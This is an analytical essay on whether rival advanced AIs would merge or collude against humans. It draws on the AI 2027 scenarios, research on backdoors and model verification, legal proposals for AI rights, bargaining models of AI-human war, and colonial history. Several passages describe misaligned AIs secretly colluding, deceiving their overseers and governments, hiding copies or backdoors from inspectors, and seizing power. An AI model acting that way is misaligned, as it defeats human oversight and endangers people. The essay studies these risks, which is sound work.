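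The threat of war limits the range of weights, but not by much. Suppose each AI's utility is the square root of its share, A would win a war with probability 0.6, and war would destroy half of everything. War is worth 0.6 × √0.5 ≈ 0.42 to A, the same as a peaceful share of 18 percent. It is worth 0.4 × √0.5 ≈ 0.28 to B, the same as 8 percent. Both therefore prefer any division that gives A between 18 and 92 percent to war, and each has a motive to commit early to the end of that range it likes best. The AIs also need a common scale for their utilities, because doubling all of A's utilities doubles A's influence on the average without changing what A would choose by itself.

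Dai also suggested that a group of AIs that can't merge but can modify themselves could all adopt the same combined aims, perhaps with a trusted third party to check that each has done so. This process might stop when two large blocs remain, because nobody would be left to act as the third party. Humans would then have no place in a bipolar world of AIs unless one of the blocs had included them.

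In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), Dai added that merged AIs would need no laws among themselves, which undercuts the economist Robin Hanson's hope that such laws would also protect people. He also pointed out that merging conflicts with corrigibility, the property of letting humans shut an AI down or change how it works. A corrigible AI apparently can't merge with one that isn't corrigible, or that answers to different people, because the successor would have to both obey and not obey the same instruction. Corrigibility therefore makes it harder for AIs to merge without humans knowing. But if merging is a large advantage, corrigible AIs will fall behind those that can merge, and developers will feel pressure to abandon corrigibility.

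### The treaty AI in *AI 2027*

The race ending of *AI 2027* imagines such a merger. An American company, OpenBrain, runs an AI called Agent-5, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, runs one called DeepCent-2. Both AIs are misaligned, with somewhat different goals. In 2028 they secretly agree to support each other against humans. Each then persuades its own country's military that the other country is building terrible weapons, and both countries put their AIs in charge of a vast build-up of robots and factories.

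In 2029 the two governments make peace and, at the AIs' suggestion, agree to replace both systems with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. The governments believe it will want both nations to flourish, but it serves a compromise between the goals of the two misaligned AIs. It has no rival, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone.

The scenario suggests that two parties without any trust could carry out the replacement in stages, with each monitoring the other. Suppose each side has computing infrastructure of size 1 and has converted 30 percent of it to the treaty AI when one side defects. The defector controls 0.7 and faces 1.3, which is the other side's whole infrastructure plus the converted part of its own. Each side could hide a few datacentres, but the treaty AI would be bound to search for them. The deterrent is weaker at the start, however, so a side that wants to cheat has a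 better chance early on. With 5 percent converted, the sides stand at 0.95 and 1.05, which is close to an even fight.

Two national blocs and two AIs end up with one outcome, but humans lose power before the AIs merge. The scenario gives December 2027 as probably the last month in which humans had a plausible chance of controlling their future. By then officials depended on Agent-5 for advice, and it had begun to steer them. The secret agreement comes months later, and Consensus-1 more than a year later. The merger removes the last possibility that one AI would need human help against the other.

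### From programs to trained networks

FairBot can reason about a copy of itself because the program is a few lines long, whereas a trained network consists of billions of numbers that nobody arranged to be readable. The formal results don't require certainty that the other program will cooperate. Critch and colleagues describe programs that look for a proof that the other will cooperate with probability at least q, and then cooperate with probability q themselves. If q is 0.9, two such programs both cooperate at least 80 percent of the time. But they still need a proof about that probability, and nobody knows how to produce one for a large network.

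Even complete access to a model may not be enough to reveal hidden behaviour. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows how a dishonest trainer can hide behaviour that a secret signal sets off, so that no efficient test finds it. If the inspector can only query the model, this works for any class of model. If the inspector can see all the weights and the training data, the proof covers only one specific construction, as *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) makes clear, and it assumes that a certain mathematical problem is hard to solve. The proof therefore doesn't show that every network can hide a planned betrayal from an inspector who reads its weights. But where such a result applies, an AI inspector has no advantage over a human one unless it can solve the hard problem.

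AIs that can't read each other's weights might make themselves more readable. Programs like FairBot cooperate only with partners whose cooperation they can verify, so an AI with unreadable weights can't win their cooperation just by being honest, which gives it a reason to rebuild itself. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4, the predecessor of Agent-5, rewrites much of its own network as long but readable code. The scenario assumes that this is feasible, but no current system can do it.

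An inspector must also verify that the weights it examined are the ones in use. Customers of AI companies already face a small version of this problem, because a provider can advertise a large model and answer with a smaller one without telling them, as *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes. According to *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026), audits that look only at a model's outputs often fail to detect realistic substitution. *API-TAIL* (2026), which proposes a test of this kind, treats a provider that substitutes only a small share of its answers as the hard case.

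An AI in a pact with another AI could use a secret model for only a tiny share of its actions. If it does so for one action in 100,000, and its partner checks 1,000 actions at random, the partner has about a 1 percent chance of checking any of the secret model's actions. The AI might need only one such action to betray its partner, and it can wait until then to use the secret model.

Checking the computation is more promising. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to check whether a server's answers fit the model it is supposed to run, and tests it on models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. The aim was to catch attackers who smuggle out a model's weights inside ordinary answers. But such a check covers only the servers the inspector knows about.

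Hidden copies are the hardest problem. An AI can show its partner a loyal copy while hiding another elsewhere, and inspecting the first won't reveal the second. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes the same problem in treaties between states. Monitoring what AIs do works only if it covers every running instance, so the paper suggests keeping a model's weights at a few physical sites, under security that the other side can check. Security good enough to stop the most capable states could take many years to build. An AI whose weights have already leaked can't show that every copy is accounted for.

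Merger avoids part of the trouble, since the merging AIs need to verify only a new system that they build together. The blogger Gatlen doubts that even this would work in the *AI 2027* scenario. If Agent-5 is much more capable than DeepCent-2, the weaker AI can't tell whether the stronger one is cheating in the design. A model's values are also tangled with the rest of its network, which makes them hard to extract and combine. Gatlen gives a 90 percent chance, on intuition alone, that Agent-5 would need more than a year to extract its own values accurately.

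Gatlen considers a simpler deal, a lottery. Suppose a war would have a 40 percent chance of leaving Agent-5 in control, a 10 percent chance of leaving DeepCent's AI in control, and a 50 percent chance of destroying both. The two could instead agree to delete one of them at random, with an 80 percent chance that Agent-5 survives. This would double each one's chances. But the loser of the draw would rather fight than accept deletion, since a fight gives it some chance of surviving. Without a way to enforce the result, the lottery would not prevent a war.

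### Whether the same tools would help humans

Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, raised a different objection to Karnofsky's argument that AIs could defeat humans by joining forces. He argued that almost every method AIs might use to trust each other would also help humans oversee them. If one AI can read another's intentions in its weights, that AI's owner can use the same technique. If AIs plot by email, an overseer can pose as an AI and ask about the plan. Owners also have access to their systems and strong reasons to examine them, while it is unclear why AIs that belong to rival companies would be open to inspection by each other.

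The objection is a good one for the near future, because Rinberg and colleagues built their check for human defenders, who can use it before any pair of AIs could. The objection also shows that stories about collusion often assume trust between AIs becomes easy while alignment stays hard. Kulveit doesn't conclude that people would be safe, because even if companies control their AIs well, companies and states run by such AIs might not serve humanity.

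One reply is that AIs may understand what humans can't. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 works out how its own mind functions. Human researchers can't follow its work, and weaker AIs can follow only some of it. People could use AIs to improve their own inspection tools, but they would then depend on the AIs doing the inspecting. In that scenario, OpenBrain's monitors are either obsolete or colluding with the system they monitor.

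Inspection also depends on whether the inspected AI is willing. Critch and colleagues note that a slow search for a proof ends at once if the program tries the right proof first. An AI that wants a partner's trust can hand over the proof along with its code. An AI that is deceiving its owner will instead make inspection harder, as Agent-4 does by giving its overseers needlessly confusing explanations. The same technique may therefore work much better between two conspirators than between an owner and an unwilling subject. Still, the conspirators have to exchange those proofs through channels that their owners don't watch, so Kulveit's point holds as long as humans control the machines and the connections between them.

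### How reliable AI agreements have to be

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the future of AI, accepts that AIs will learn to coordinate well but expects the ability to grow by degrees. Today's AIs can't merge. If they get better at it gradually, power should also concentrate gradually, and people would notice the early harms and could pull back before the later ones. He also expects humans to hand over control of the world when AIs coordinate only modestly better than people do, so flawless coordination among AIs would become a problem only after humans were no longer in charge.

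Gradual progress can still lead to AIs that act as one. A pact between AIs also doesn't have to be flawless to exclude humans. In the pie example, humans had nothing useful to offer once deals with them were less than half as reliable as deals between AIs. If deals with humans hold 25 percent of the time, deals between AIs that hold 60 percent of the time are enough to exclude humans.

Whether people would pull back is also uncertain. Dai's argument about competition implies that companies would be at a disadvantage if they kept their AIs bad at coordinating, and early cooperation between AIs would mostly look like a useful product. Barnett's argument counts against a sudden conspiracy among systems like today's, but it is less reassuring about human power in the long run, because Barnett assumes that humans will hand over control anyway.

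### How humans might join

An AI could rely on a human institution without knowing what its members think, if the institution's rules were open and hard to change. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) describes institutions as a way to make conditional promises binding, for example by changing the payoffs or by linking one interaction to later ones. Critch and colleagues imagine a "cooperative affidavit", in which two institutions inspect each other's policies, culture and staff, and confirm that each will cooperate once it knows that the other will. They then sign a statement that both will cooperate. Like the FairBots' proof, the statement works by giving each side the knowledge it needed. It isn't a contract and carries no penalty.

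Barasz and colleagues warn that applying their results to governments isn't straightforward. A government can publish its laws, but voters can replace it, and its successor can repeal those laws. Even if an AI could trust a government completely, the government would still need to know that the AI would keep its side of an agreement.

Humans can verify some things for themselves. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a variation on *AI 2027*, describes a treaty that begins with crude physical measures. Governments shut down about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power and cut the fast cables between the remaining chips. Inspectors can confirm this without understanding the AIs' weights. The shutdown is extremely expensive, but it allows nearly a year for producing chips that can run only the treaty AI.

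For the treaty AI itself, the humans in this scenario rely on Elara-3, an aligned AI that works for the United States. Two misaligned AIs, Agent-4 and a Chinese AI, negotiate with Elara-3 because American computing power makes it too strong to ignore. They agree that the Chinese AI will get 50 percent of space, Agent-4 will get 25 percent, and Elara-3 will manage the other 25 percent on behalf of the United States and its allies. The three design the treaty AI together to enforce this division. The project's author admits taking the idea of a treaty AI from *AI 2027*, so the two scenarios aren't independent evidence that AIs would choose this method.

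The governments of China and the countries that host Agent-4 also accept the treaty. Their own AIs never tell them about the division of space, and they can't check what the treaty AI will really do. Elara-3 later helps overthrow China's government and other authoritarian regimes, and the remaining countries join a world government led by the United States.

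## Whether laws among rival AIs would protect humans

AIs that can't merge with each other or verify each other's promises still need a way to settle who owns what. People use property and contract law for this. If rival AIs did the same, their law might also cover humans who had become too weak to defend themselves.

In *Prefer Law to Values*, Hanson (2009) asks readers to imagine that they must leave their country and choose another. They would want a place where they could buy what they liked and nobody would rob them. Few would choose a country because its people were stupid and sickly, or because most of them gave the right answers in a survey of values. Hanson thinks people should choose their future AIs in the same way. While AIs are only moderately capable, humans can work and trade with them. Once AIs are vastly more capable, humans will be like people who retire abroad and live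 on what they own. He expects the world to be so rich by then that even a modest income will buy a comfortable life.

His one condition is that the AIs keep the peace with humans by the same law that they use among themselves. The retirees have no useful skills, so the locals need some other reason to respect their property. A shared law gives them one if taking the retirees' property would weaken the law that protects their own.

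### Why robbing one owner worries the others

*Prefer Law to Values* says little about how this would work, but *Might law save us from uncaring AI* offers an explanation. It starts with one AI facing one person. The AI gains from robbing the person if the property, minus the cost of taking it, is worth more than whatever the person would produce with it. That could become true soon after AIs overtake people. In a large group, however, law amounts to a commitment by everybody to side with whoever is being robbed, so the robbers need a majority, weighted by power, to abandon that commitment together.

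Such a majority is hard to assemble because anyone who hears of the plan can report it. Its members also have to worry that some of them could be the next victims, since everybody has more reason to expect another attempt once a majority has robbed one minority.

Suppose that 19 AIs own 5 percent of the world's wealth each, and humans own the other 5 percent. If the AIs seize the human share and split it equally, each AI's share rises from 5 to about 5.26 percent. But if the seizure leads owners to invest less and spend more on guards, and this cuts total wealth by more than 5 percent, every AI ends up poorer. If the human share were smaller, a smaller loss would be enough to make the seizure unprofitable.

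The waste deters the AIs in this example. Fear of being robbed next is a weaker deterrent than it may seem, because an AI that may be robbed later may also share in the loot from robbing others. *The case for AI property rights* points out that even an AI that nobody robs will find little to buy if the others stop working and investing. It gives the example of Alaska, which has roughly $1 trillion of wealth apart from federal property. If the rest of the United States expropriated that wealth, the gain would be about $3,000 per American, a poor return for making every other state's property insecure.

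But Americans also think it would be wrong to rob Alaskans. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* admits that the safety of most minorities is weak evidence that law protects them, since compassion could explain it equally well. A better test is how people treat those they wouldn't mind robbing, such as criminals and hated minorities. The post guesses that law protects even them to some extent, but offers no systematic evidence.

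The Portuguese Inquisition shows that robbing one group of owners can make other owners' claims less secure, but that this may not stop the robbery. The Inquisition seized the assets of merchants it accused of secretly practising Judaism. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) quotes at length the historian Pieter Emmer, who writes that creditors couldn't recover their loans from imprisoned merchants, so foreigners became reluctant to do business in Portugal. The Inquisition continued because it kept the proceeds while others bore much of the cost.

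### A rule that excludes only humans

The AIs could avoid most of the waste if everybody understood that the robbery would stop with humans, and the difference between humans and AIs is an unusually obvious place to draw a line. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* points out that such a line makes humans less safe, because each AI can expect the others to join in without recruiting them secretly and has little reason to see the seizure as a precedent for robbing AIs. In the example, if wealth falls by only 1 percent because the AIs trust each other to stop there, each ends up with about 5.21 and the robbery pays.

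The post therefore recommends blurring the line between humans and AIs, with many different kinds of AI, mixtures of human and machine, and friendships and trade across the boundary. It calls separate legal systems for the two a terrible idea. These measures might help, but I doubt they would hide the line for long from AIs with a motive to find it. A commenter on *Chalmers Reply #2*, a later post by Hanson, objects that property is only a social convention. AIs could keep the convention and change who counts as an owner.

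Dai replies in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* that merged AIs would need no laws among themselves, because the terms of the merger fix what each AI gets. They could take everything from humans without disturbing those terms, so no AI would have to worry about the precedent. Dai concludes that working to preserve human legal institutions would probably be futile to the extent that AIs become able to merge. An abstract for a talk at the University of Oxford argues more generally that people need rules because they process little information, show favouritism and struggle to coordinate in large numbers, and that agents without these limits therefore have less reason to value the rule of law.

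As the last section explained, merging trained networks is much harder than this reply suggests, so AIs might need property law for years before they can do it. But humans would need the law's protection for as long as they hoped to live in retirement, even after the AIs had found something better and no longer needed it.

### Changing the payoffs between humans and AIs

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein propose giving AIs legal rights so that humans and AIs have reason to keep the peace. They consider AIs that have different goals from humans, can plan strategically and have roughly human-level power. Under present law, such an AI is a company's property. The company will want to replace it with one that serves the company better, and police and courts will back the company. The AI therefore has a motive to disable humans before they disable it.

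Their model has two players, "AIs" and "humans". Each can attack, meaning that it tries to disable the other permanently, or ignore the other and pursue its own goals. The first number in each cell is the AIs' payoff:

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both attack and get 1,000 instead of 3,000.

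A right not to be deleted could change this. Suppose humans may still make AIs work for them but must treat them better, so that the AIs get 1,500 from obeying and humans get 3,500. The AIs then prefer obeying to a war worth 1,000, and humans prefer this arrangement to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AIs alone. But the arrangement is fragile. If a one-sided attack yields 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans have only that much to share, and the AIs need more than 1,000 of it to obey. That leaves humans with less than they would get by leaving the AIs alone. The AIs also have reason to doubt the promise, since humans get less whenever they treat the AIs better.

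Salib and Goldstein therefore prefer rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. A contract not to attack would be worthless, because no court would be left to punish the winner. But courts can enforce small bargains, such as computing power in exchange for a vaccine. In the model, each side gets 3 from a trade that both honour, 2 if only one does, and 1 if neither does. Either side can still attack, but that ends the trading for good. After 1,667 honest trades, each has earned more than the 5,000 it could have got from a successful surprise attack:

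| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| **AIs trade** | 0 and 5,000 | more than 5,000 each |

The model ignores discounting, which can make any number of trades insufficient, though Salib and Goldstein say it would generally just increase the number required. With a discount factor γ from one trade to the next, an endless series of trades is worth 3 / (1 − γ), which exceeds 5,000 only if γ is above 0.9994. With one trade a day, 0.9994 means valuing next year at about 80 percent of this year, which is not especially patient. But γ also has to include the risk that the relationship will end before the next trade, which lowers it.

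Mutual attack also remains an equilibrium, since a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too. Suppose lasting peace is worth 10,000 to the AIs, and they think humans will attack with probability p. The expected value of trading is 10,000(1 − p), and that of attacking is 1,000p + 5,000(1 − p), so the AIs should trade if p is below five-sixths. If peace is worth only 5,500, p must be below one-third. Salib and Goldstein want humans to grant the rights before AIs are dangerous, as a sacrifice that signals they intend to cooperate.

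Some evidence about people supports the general idea that trade encourages peace. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today, and Israelis became more likely to vote for peace after researchers gave them a chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks. In both cases the two sides had roughly similar abilities, and neither could do without the other as easily as advanced AIs might do without humans.

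### When humans have little to sell

Trade in existing resources can't keep the peace for long, because it stops once each resource belongs to whoever values it most. For peace to last after that, AIs must want human labour. Salib and Goldstein argue that AIs might want it even if they do every job better than humans. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she saves money by paying an accountant $300, because she can earn $500 in that time. An AI that wants to find prime numbers might likewise pay humans to maintain its servers.

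AIs can copy themselves, so their time isn't scarce in the way the lawyer's is. The argument works if the scarce resource is something humans don't need, such as advanced chips. When a human does a job, the AI can use those chips for something it values more. If the scarce resource is energy, which humans need to survive, the AI does better by taking the energy and letting humans die. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this, and they accept that rights are useless against an AI that can defeat humans while losing almost nothing.

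Rights could even help an AI reach that point, by letting it get rich and buy more power. They propose attaching duties to these rights, such as a ban on an AI improving its own capabilities without human oversight, and punishing violations severely. They also suggest a system that could cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs attacked, which would hurt the AIs much more than humans. Both proposals assume that humans still have a state that can inspect and punish AIs.

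None of this requires rival AIs. The model treats all AIs as one player, and Salib and Goldstein think the first AI of this kind may well be the only one that matters, however many copies of it exist. A single AI would have reason to spare humans if it wanted their work or feared the damage they could do. Once humans can no longer offer useful work or threaten damage, the only protection left is the kind Hanson describes, which requires rival AIs.

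### Why a good bargain can fail

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein explains why humans and AIs might fight even when a peaceful deal would be better for both. He uses a standard model from the study of war. If each side has a 50 percent chance of winning and war destroys 20 percent of the resources, war is worth 40 percent of the total to each side, so any peaceful division that gives each more than 40 percent is better for both.

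Poor information can leave no division that both sides prefer to war. If both sides think they have a 70 percent chance of winning, each expects 56 percent from war, and no division can give both that much. Goldstein thinks such disagreement is especially likely because AI abilities are hard to measure, nobody has fought such a war before, and many humans may refuse to believe that AIs could win.

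Shifting power is a harder problem because better information doesn't solve it. Suppose the winner of a war would get 80 percent of the resources, and humans' chance of winning is 0.7 today but will fall to 0.2 in a year. War today would give humans an expected 0.7 × 80 = 56 percent. After the shift, the AIs could expect 0.8 × 80 = 64 percent from war, so they would accept no deal that left humans more than 36 percent. If the resources last ten years, even a deal that gave humans everything in the first year would average only 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 36 = 42 percent. Humans therefore do better by attacking now, and AIs that expect this have a reason to strike first. Goldstein notes that sides can often bargain their way through gradual shifts, so sudden jumps in AI ability worry him most.

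Enemies often limit a war by respecting a conspicuous boundary, such as a river or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. The economist Thomas Schelling called such boundaries focal points. They work best when both sides have something to lose if the other crosses them. AIs may have no civilians or cities, and their data centres may be in human cities. The contrast between humans and AIs therefore offers few boundaries that would limit a war, though it offers an obvious line for excluding humans from the law. Goldstein suggests creating symmetry, for example by giving AIs a territory such as Antarctica, or by publishing a list that matches each human city with a cluster of computers.

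### How many AIs the protection requires

The law can protect humans who have nothing to sell only if plotting against them is difficult. Suppose all AIs have equal power, a majority can rob humans, and each AI that hears of the plot has a 10 percent chance of reporting it. Among five AIs, the plotter needs two recruits and has a 0.9², or 81 percent, chance of escaping detection. Among 20, it needs ten recruits, and the chance falls to 35 percent. Among a thousand, it needs 500 and has practically no chance of escaping detection.

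But if those thousand AIs are copies from five families of equal size, and all copies in a family respond alike, the plotter needs only two families besides its own, and its chance is back to 81 percent. A family with more than half the power needs no help. The protection requires many AIs that decide independently, with power spread widely enough that no small group holds a majority. The AIs must also be unable to merge easily, and must expect a seizure of human property to endanger their own. If all of them can see that only humans are at risk, they don't need to plot in secret, and a thousand independent AIs may be no safer for humans than five.

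Even if laws among rival AIs did protect humans, that protection would not make humans a centre of power. Retirees living abroad, for example, can sue a thief, but they can't stop the locals from changing the law. Salib and Goldstein observe that immigrants without a vote usually keep their property, because a government that taxed it away would lose the benefits of dealing with them. Humans with nothing to trade would not have that safeguard.

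*Give AIs a stake in the future* expresses the hope that AIs with an interest in the present legal system will let people keep their shares in companies and let governments tax AIs to pay everyone an income. People could keep their shares as long as the AIs respected property law, but the tax would work only if the AIs also obeyed a human government. AIs could have excellent reasons to uphold property among themselves without obeying a human government. Thousands of human owners might then live well and compete with each other in business, but the same AIs would enforce all their claims, and no owner could resist if those AIs changed the rules.

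## What history shows about weak parties between rival powers

People who can't change the rules may still gain from a quarrel between those who can. Ruthenis and Cannell, who disagree about whether rival AIs would ally against humans, both appeal to colonial history. Ruthenis illustrates his argument about frequent negotiation with a pre-industrial tribe that tries to play two hostile colonising nations against each other, but the nations agree to cheat it. He thinks real colonisers from rival nations cooperated in much the same way. Cannell answers that the colonisers mostly fought each other in a race to colonise the world, while native peoples picked sides. He thinks their choice of ally mattered. The Cherokees, for example, fared much better than the Susquehannock and the Pequot. He doesn't claim that the colonised generally came out ahead.

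### The Iroquois between Britain and France

The Iroquois Confederacy, or Haudenosaunee, was a league of five and later six nations in what is now New York. In the late seventeenth century it was allied with the English against the French. According to the chapter *The Mourning Wars Come to Haudenosaunee Homelands, 1687–1701* in *Iroquoia*, a history of the Confederacy, French invasions led to the destruction of the main settlements of every nation except the Cayuga, and the English repeatedly failed to send useful help. In 1701 the Iroquois made peace with the French and their native allies but kept their English alliance. They stayed out of later imperial wars and traded with both sides, and more than forty years of peace followed.

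The Iroquois could do this because each empire needed them, or at least needed them not to join the other. According to the Government of Canada's *The Imperial Wars*, New France had about 12,000 inhabitants in 1689 and the British colonies more than 250,000, so the French depended on native allies. During the War of the Spanish Succession (1702–1713), the Iroquois negotiated an informal truce between Canada and New York, which kept the fighting away from their own towns. But the treaty that ended the war transferred Acadia from France to Britain, including the lands of the Mi'kmaq and Abenaki. They had not agreed to it, and an Abenaki chief replied that the French king could give away only what belonged to him.

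Neutrality became harder to keep when Britain and France fought for control of the continent in the 1750s. *Haudenosaunee Communities and Imperial Warfare, 1744–1763* reports that the British agent William Johnson spent nearly £20,000 in nineteen months to win Iroquois support. When the French besieged Fort Oswego in 1756, only two Onondaga men helped the British. Johnson then began to reserve his help for those who would fight. In 1758 he told neutral Cayuga visitors that his smiths were too busy mending his own warriors' weapons to work on theirs. Crop failures and epidemics had made such help hard to do without.

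Iroquois neutrality was valuable because Britain had a rival in France. In 1759 the Iroquois helped to defeat that rival by joining the British attack on Fort Niagara. After Britain captured Québec that year and Montréal the next, Iroquois men could no longer demand cash and provisions for military service.

France's native allies had begun to lose influence even before France lost the war. Native fighters made up 71 percent of the French force (637 of 900) that routed a British army on the Monongahela River in 1755. They made up 21 percent of the army that besieged Fort William Henry in 1757, after France had sent thousands of its own soldiers. These were different campaigns, so the figures don't show a clear trend. But when warriors arrived after a battle in 1758, the French commander, General Montcalm, told them he no longer needed them. The colony's governor, who still thought native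 allies crucial, reprimanded him.

After 1763 the Iroquois could no longer threaten to side with the French. World History Commons' *Excerpts from the Treaty of Fort Stanwix (1768)* explains that they kept some bargaining power because they could still make a war expensive. At Fort Stanwix they gave up an enormous area but protected their homeland in New York, largely by selling claims in the Ohio country, which harmed the Shawnee, Delawares and other dependent nations. Johnson, the British negotiator, pressed the chiefs in private meetings at night and offered the Oneidas an extra five hundred dollars, plus a present for each chief, to move the boundary further west. An Iroquois speaker had warned that white people would "forget their agreements for the sake of our Lands".

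He had good reason to say so. *Haudenosaunee Settlement Patterns and Subsistence Strategies in the Late-Colonial Period, 1763–1783* describes how Britain drew an earlier boundary in 1763 but failed to provide enough troops to enforce it. New York's colonial population grew from 65,000 in 1740 to 160,000 in 1770, which would have put pressure on the Iroquois even if France had kept Canada.

The American Revolution again put the Iroquois between two rival powers, but this time their nations took different sides. In 1779 American armies destroyed dozens of native communities and their food stores. The peace treaty of 1783 ignored the Iroquois, according to EBSCO's *Treaty of Fort Stanwix*, although American negotiators were to reconfirm the land rights of the Oneidas and Tuscaroras, who had sided with the Americans. Cannell is right that the choice of ally mattered here, but the benefit didn't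 last, because New York State acquired nearly all of the Oneidas' land over the following decades.

### Tlaxcala's reward

Tlaxcala, a state east of the Aztec capital, helped Hernán Cortés conquer Mexico. The historian Gibson points out in *Significación de la historia tlaxcalteca en el siglo XVI* that the Tlaxcalans first fought the Spaniards in 1519 and became their allies only after losing. They then supplied many soldiers, took in the Spaniards who had fled the Aztec capital, and helped capture it in 1521. That left the Spaniards without a serious rival in central Mexico, so Tlaxcala's reward depended on the Spanish king's goodwill.

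The Tlaxcalans petitioned the king skilfully. Their detailed petitions seem to have left out the battles of 1519, and they received a long list of privileges. Gibson thinks historians have exaggerated the value of these privileges. Many were purely honorary. The exemption from tribute never took effect, and Tlaxcalans still had to work on projects outside their province. By 1600 there were many more Spaniards and far fewer Tlaxcalans, settlers' cattle were damaging the crops, and officials of the native government had gone to jail because they couldn't pay the royal tribute.

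Bustamante López (2008), reviewing a book by the historian Andrea Martínez Baracs, gives a more favourable account, in which Tlaxcala's native council kept some autonomy until the end of the colonial period. The two accounts are compatible, because Gibson examines what the privileges did for ordinary people in the first century of colonial rule, while Martínez Baracs examines whether the institution survived. Tlaxcala ran many of its own affairs for nearly three centuries while paying tribute to a king it could not resist. That is much better than most conquered peoples managed, but it doesn't make Tlaxcala a centre of power.

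Tlaxcala's autonomy was also worth defending long after the conquest. Bustamante explains in *Antiguo Régimen, privilegios y modernidad política* that the colonial authorities broke it in 1815 by putting the province under the army's command. But according to Palma Linares in *Cartografía y estadística de Tlaxcala, 1849*, Tlaxcala later escaped annexation by neighbouring Puebla and became a Mexican state in 1857.

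### Partition, and one escape from it

Poland comes closest to Ruthenis's story. Russia, Prussia and Austria each took part of it in 1772. In 1790 Poland tried to use its neighbours' rivalry by allying with Prussia. When Russia invaded two years later, Prussia sent no help, and in 1793 it joined Russia in a second partition. Russia could offer Prussia Polish land, which Prussia valued more than an alliance with Poland. In 1795 the three powers took the rest, and Poland did not regain its independence until 1918.

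*State Death in the International System* (Fazal 2004) offers an explanation that fits this case. A buffer state lies between two rivals, and each fears that the other will seize it and grow stronger. Neither can credibly promise to leave it alone. Suppose each rival has a strength of 10 and the buffer would add 3. If one takes it, the balance becomes 13 to 10. If they split it equally, each has 11.5, and neither has to fear that the other will take it first. Partition can therefore keep the rivals evenly matched while the buffer state disappears.

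Fazal's statistical analysis finds that buffer states are significantly more likely to die than other states. *Political Geography and the Survival of States* (2025), a chapter by the political scientist Lemke, finds strong support for the same conclusion. Gleditsch notes in a short review that Lemke's data also cover groups that control territory without foreign recognition. One explanation is that the weak lose because the strong don't trust each other, whereas Ruthenis expects the weak to lose because the strong deal with each other so easily.

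No African rulers took part in the Berlin Conference of 1884–85. European governments, with the United States and the Ottoman Empire, agreed on trade in the Congo basin and on rules for new claims along the African coast. They settled most of the borders in separate deals before and after the conference. African rulers could offer trade, soldiers and treaties that one European power could show to another, but by 1914 only Ethiopia and Liberia were independent. Ethiopia had defeated an Italian army in 1896, partly with rifles bought from Europeans. The colonial powers went to war with each other in 1914, but this didn't free the people they ruled. The winners divided Germany's African colonies among themselves.

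Siam, now Thailand, did much better. It lay between British Burma and French Indochina, opened itself to foreign trade, and gave up outlying territory to both empires. In 1896 Britain and France agreed to keep their troops out of its central river basin, mainly to avoid a dangerous common border. Siam benefited without being a party to the agreement. It governed itself throughout, though for decades its courts had no authority over many foreigners. Fazal, in *State Death*, allows for rare buffer states that survive because something limits what their neighbours can or want to do.

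### What the cases have in common

| Weak party | Did the strong coordinate? | What it could offer | Did it keep self-rule? | What ended the arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iroquois | On some truces and treaties | Fighters, furs, neutrality | Yes, until the Revolution | France's defeat, then settlement and invasion |
| Tlaxcala | No, Spaniards and Aztecs fought | Soldiers, food, shelter | Partly, under the Spanish king | Army control in 1815 |
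| Poland | Yes, to divide it | An alliance | No | Partition in 1795 |
| African states | Yes, on rules and borders | Trade, labour, soldiers | Very few did | Independence, mostly after 1950 |
| Siam | Yes, to spare its centre | Trade, land, a barrier | Yes, with limits | Japan's invasion in 1941 |

The Iroquois and Tlaxcalans gained a great deal from wars between stronger powers, and Cannell's account fits the course of such contests better than Ruthenis's does. But the powers often made peace without consulting weaker parties, and an ally became much less useful to its patron once the patron had won. Ruthenis's account fits many of these settlements.

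Ruthenis's explanation fits these cases less well than his prediction does. The Iroquois met British officials constantly, and in 1768 they negotiated the boundary in person. Their position was weak because they had nobody else to turn to. Siam was absent from the talks that protected it. How often the parties talked seems to have mattered less than what the strong ones wanted and whether the weak could still help or hurt them. *From borderlands to borders* (Adelman and Aron, 1999) finds something similar in several regions of North America. Native peoples could resist colonial plans while Britain, France and Spain competed, but they lost much of that ability when new nation states fixed their borders.

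The weak parties were also rivals with one another. Tlaxcalans helped defeat the Aztecs, and the Iroquois sold land that the Shawnee used. Likewise, if some people allied successfully with powerful AIs, they might keep their privileges while everybody else lost power.

Five famous cases can't show how often any of this happens. Historians have studied them because they are dramatic or well documented, and many small peoples left few records. Fazal's statistics avoid that problem, but they compare buffer states with all other states, including those with no dangerous neighbour. They therefore don't show whether it is safer to face one strong power or two, which people choosing between a world with one dominant AI and a world with several would want to know. The Iroquois were worse off facing Britain alone, but their losses after 1763 were also partly due to the growth of the settler population.

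Fazal also found, more hopefully, that violent state death virtually ceased after 1945 and that a state's power is only weakly related to its survival. Weak states can apparently last when strong ones stop treating conquest as acceptable, whatever the reason for the change. For humans to have that kind of protection from AIs, the AIs would need to adopt such a norm and keep it.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

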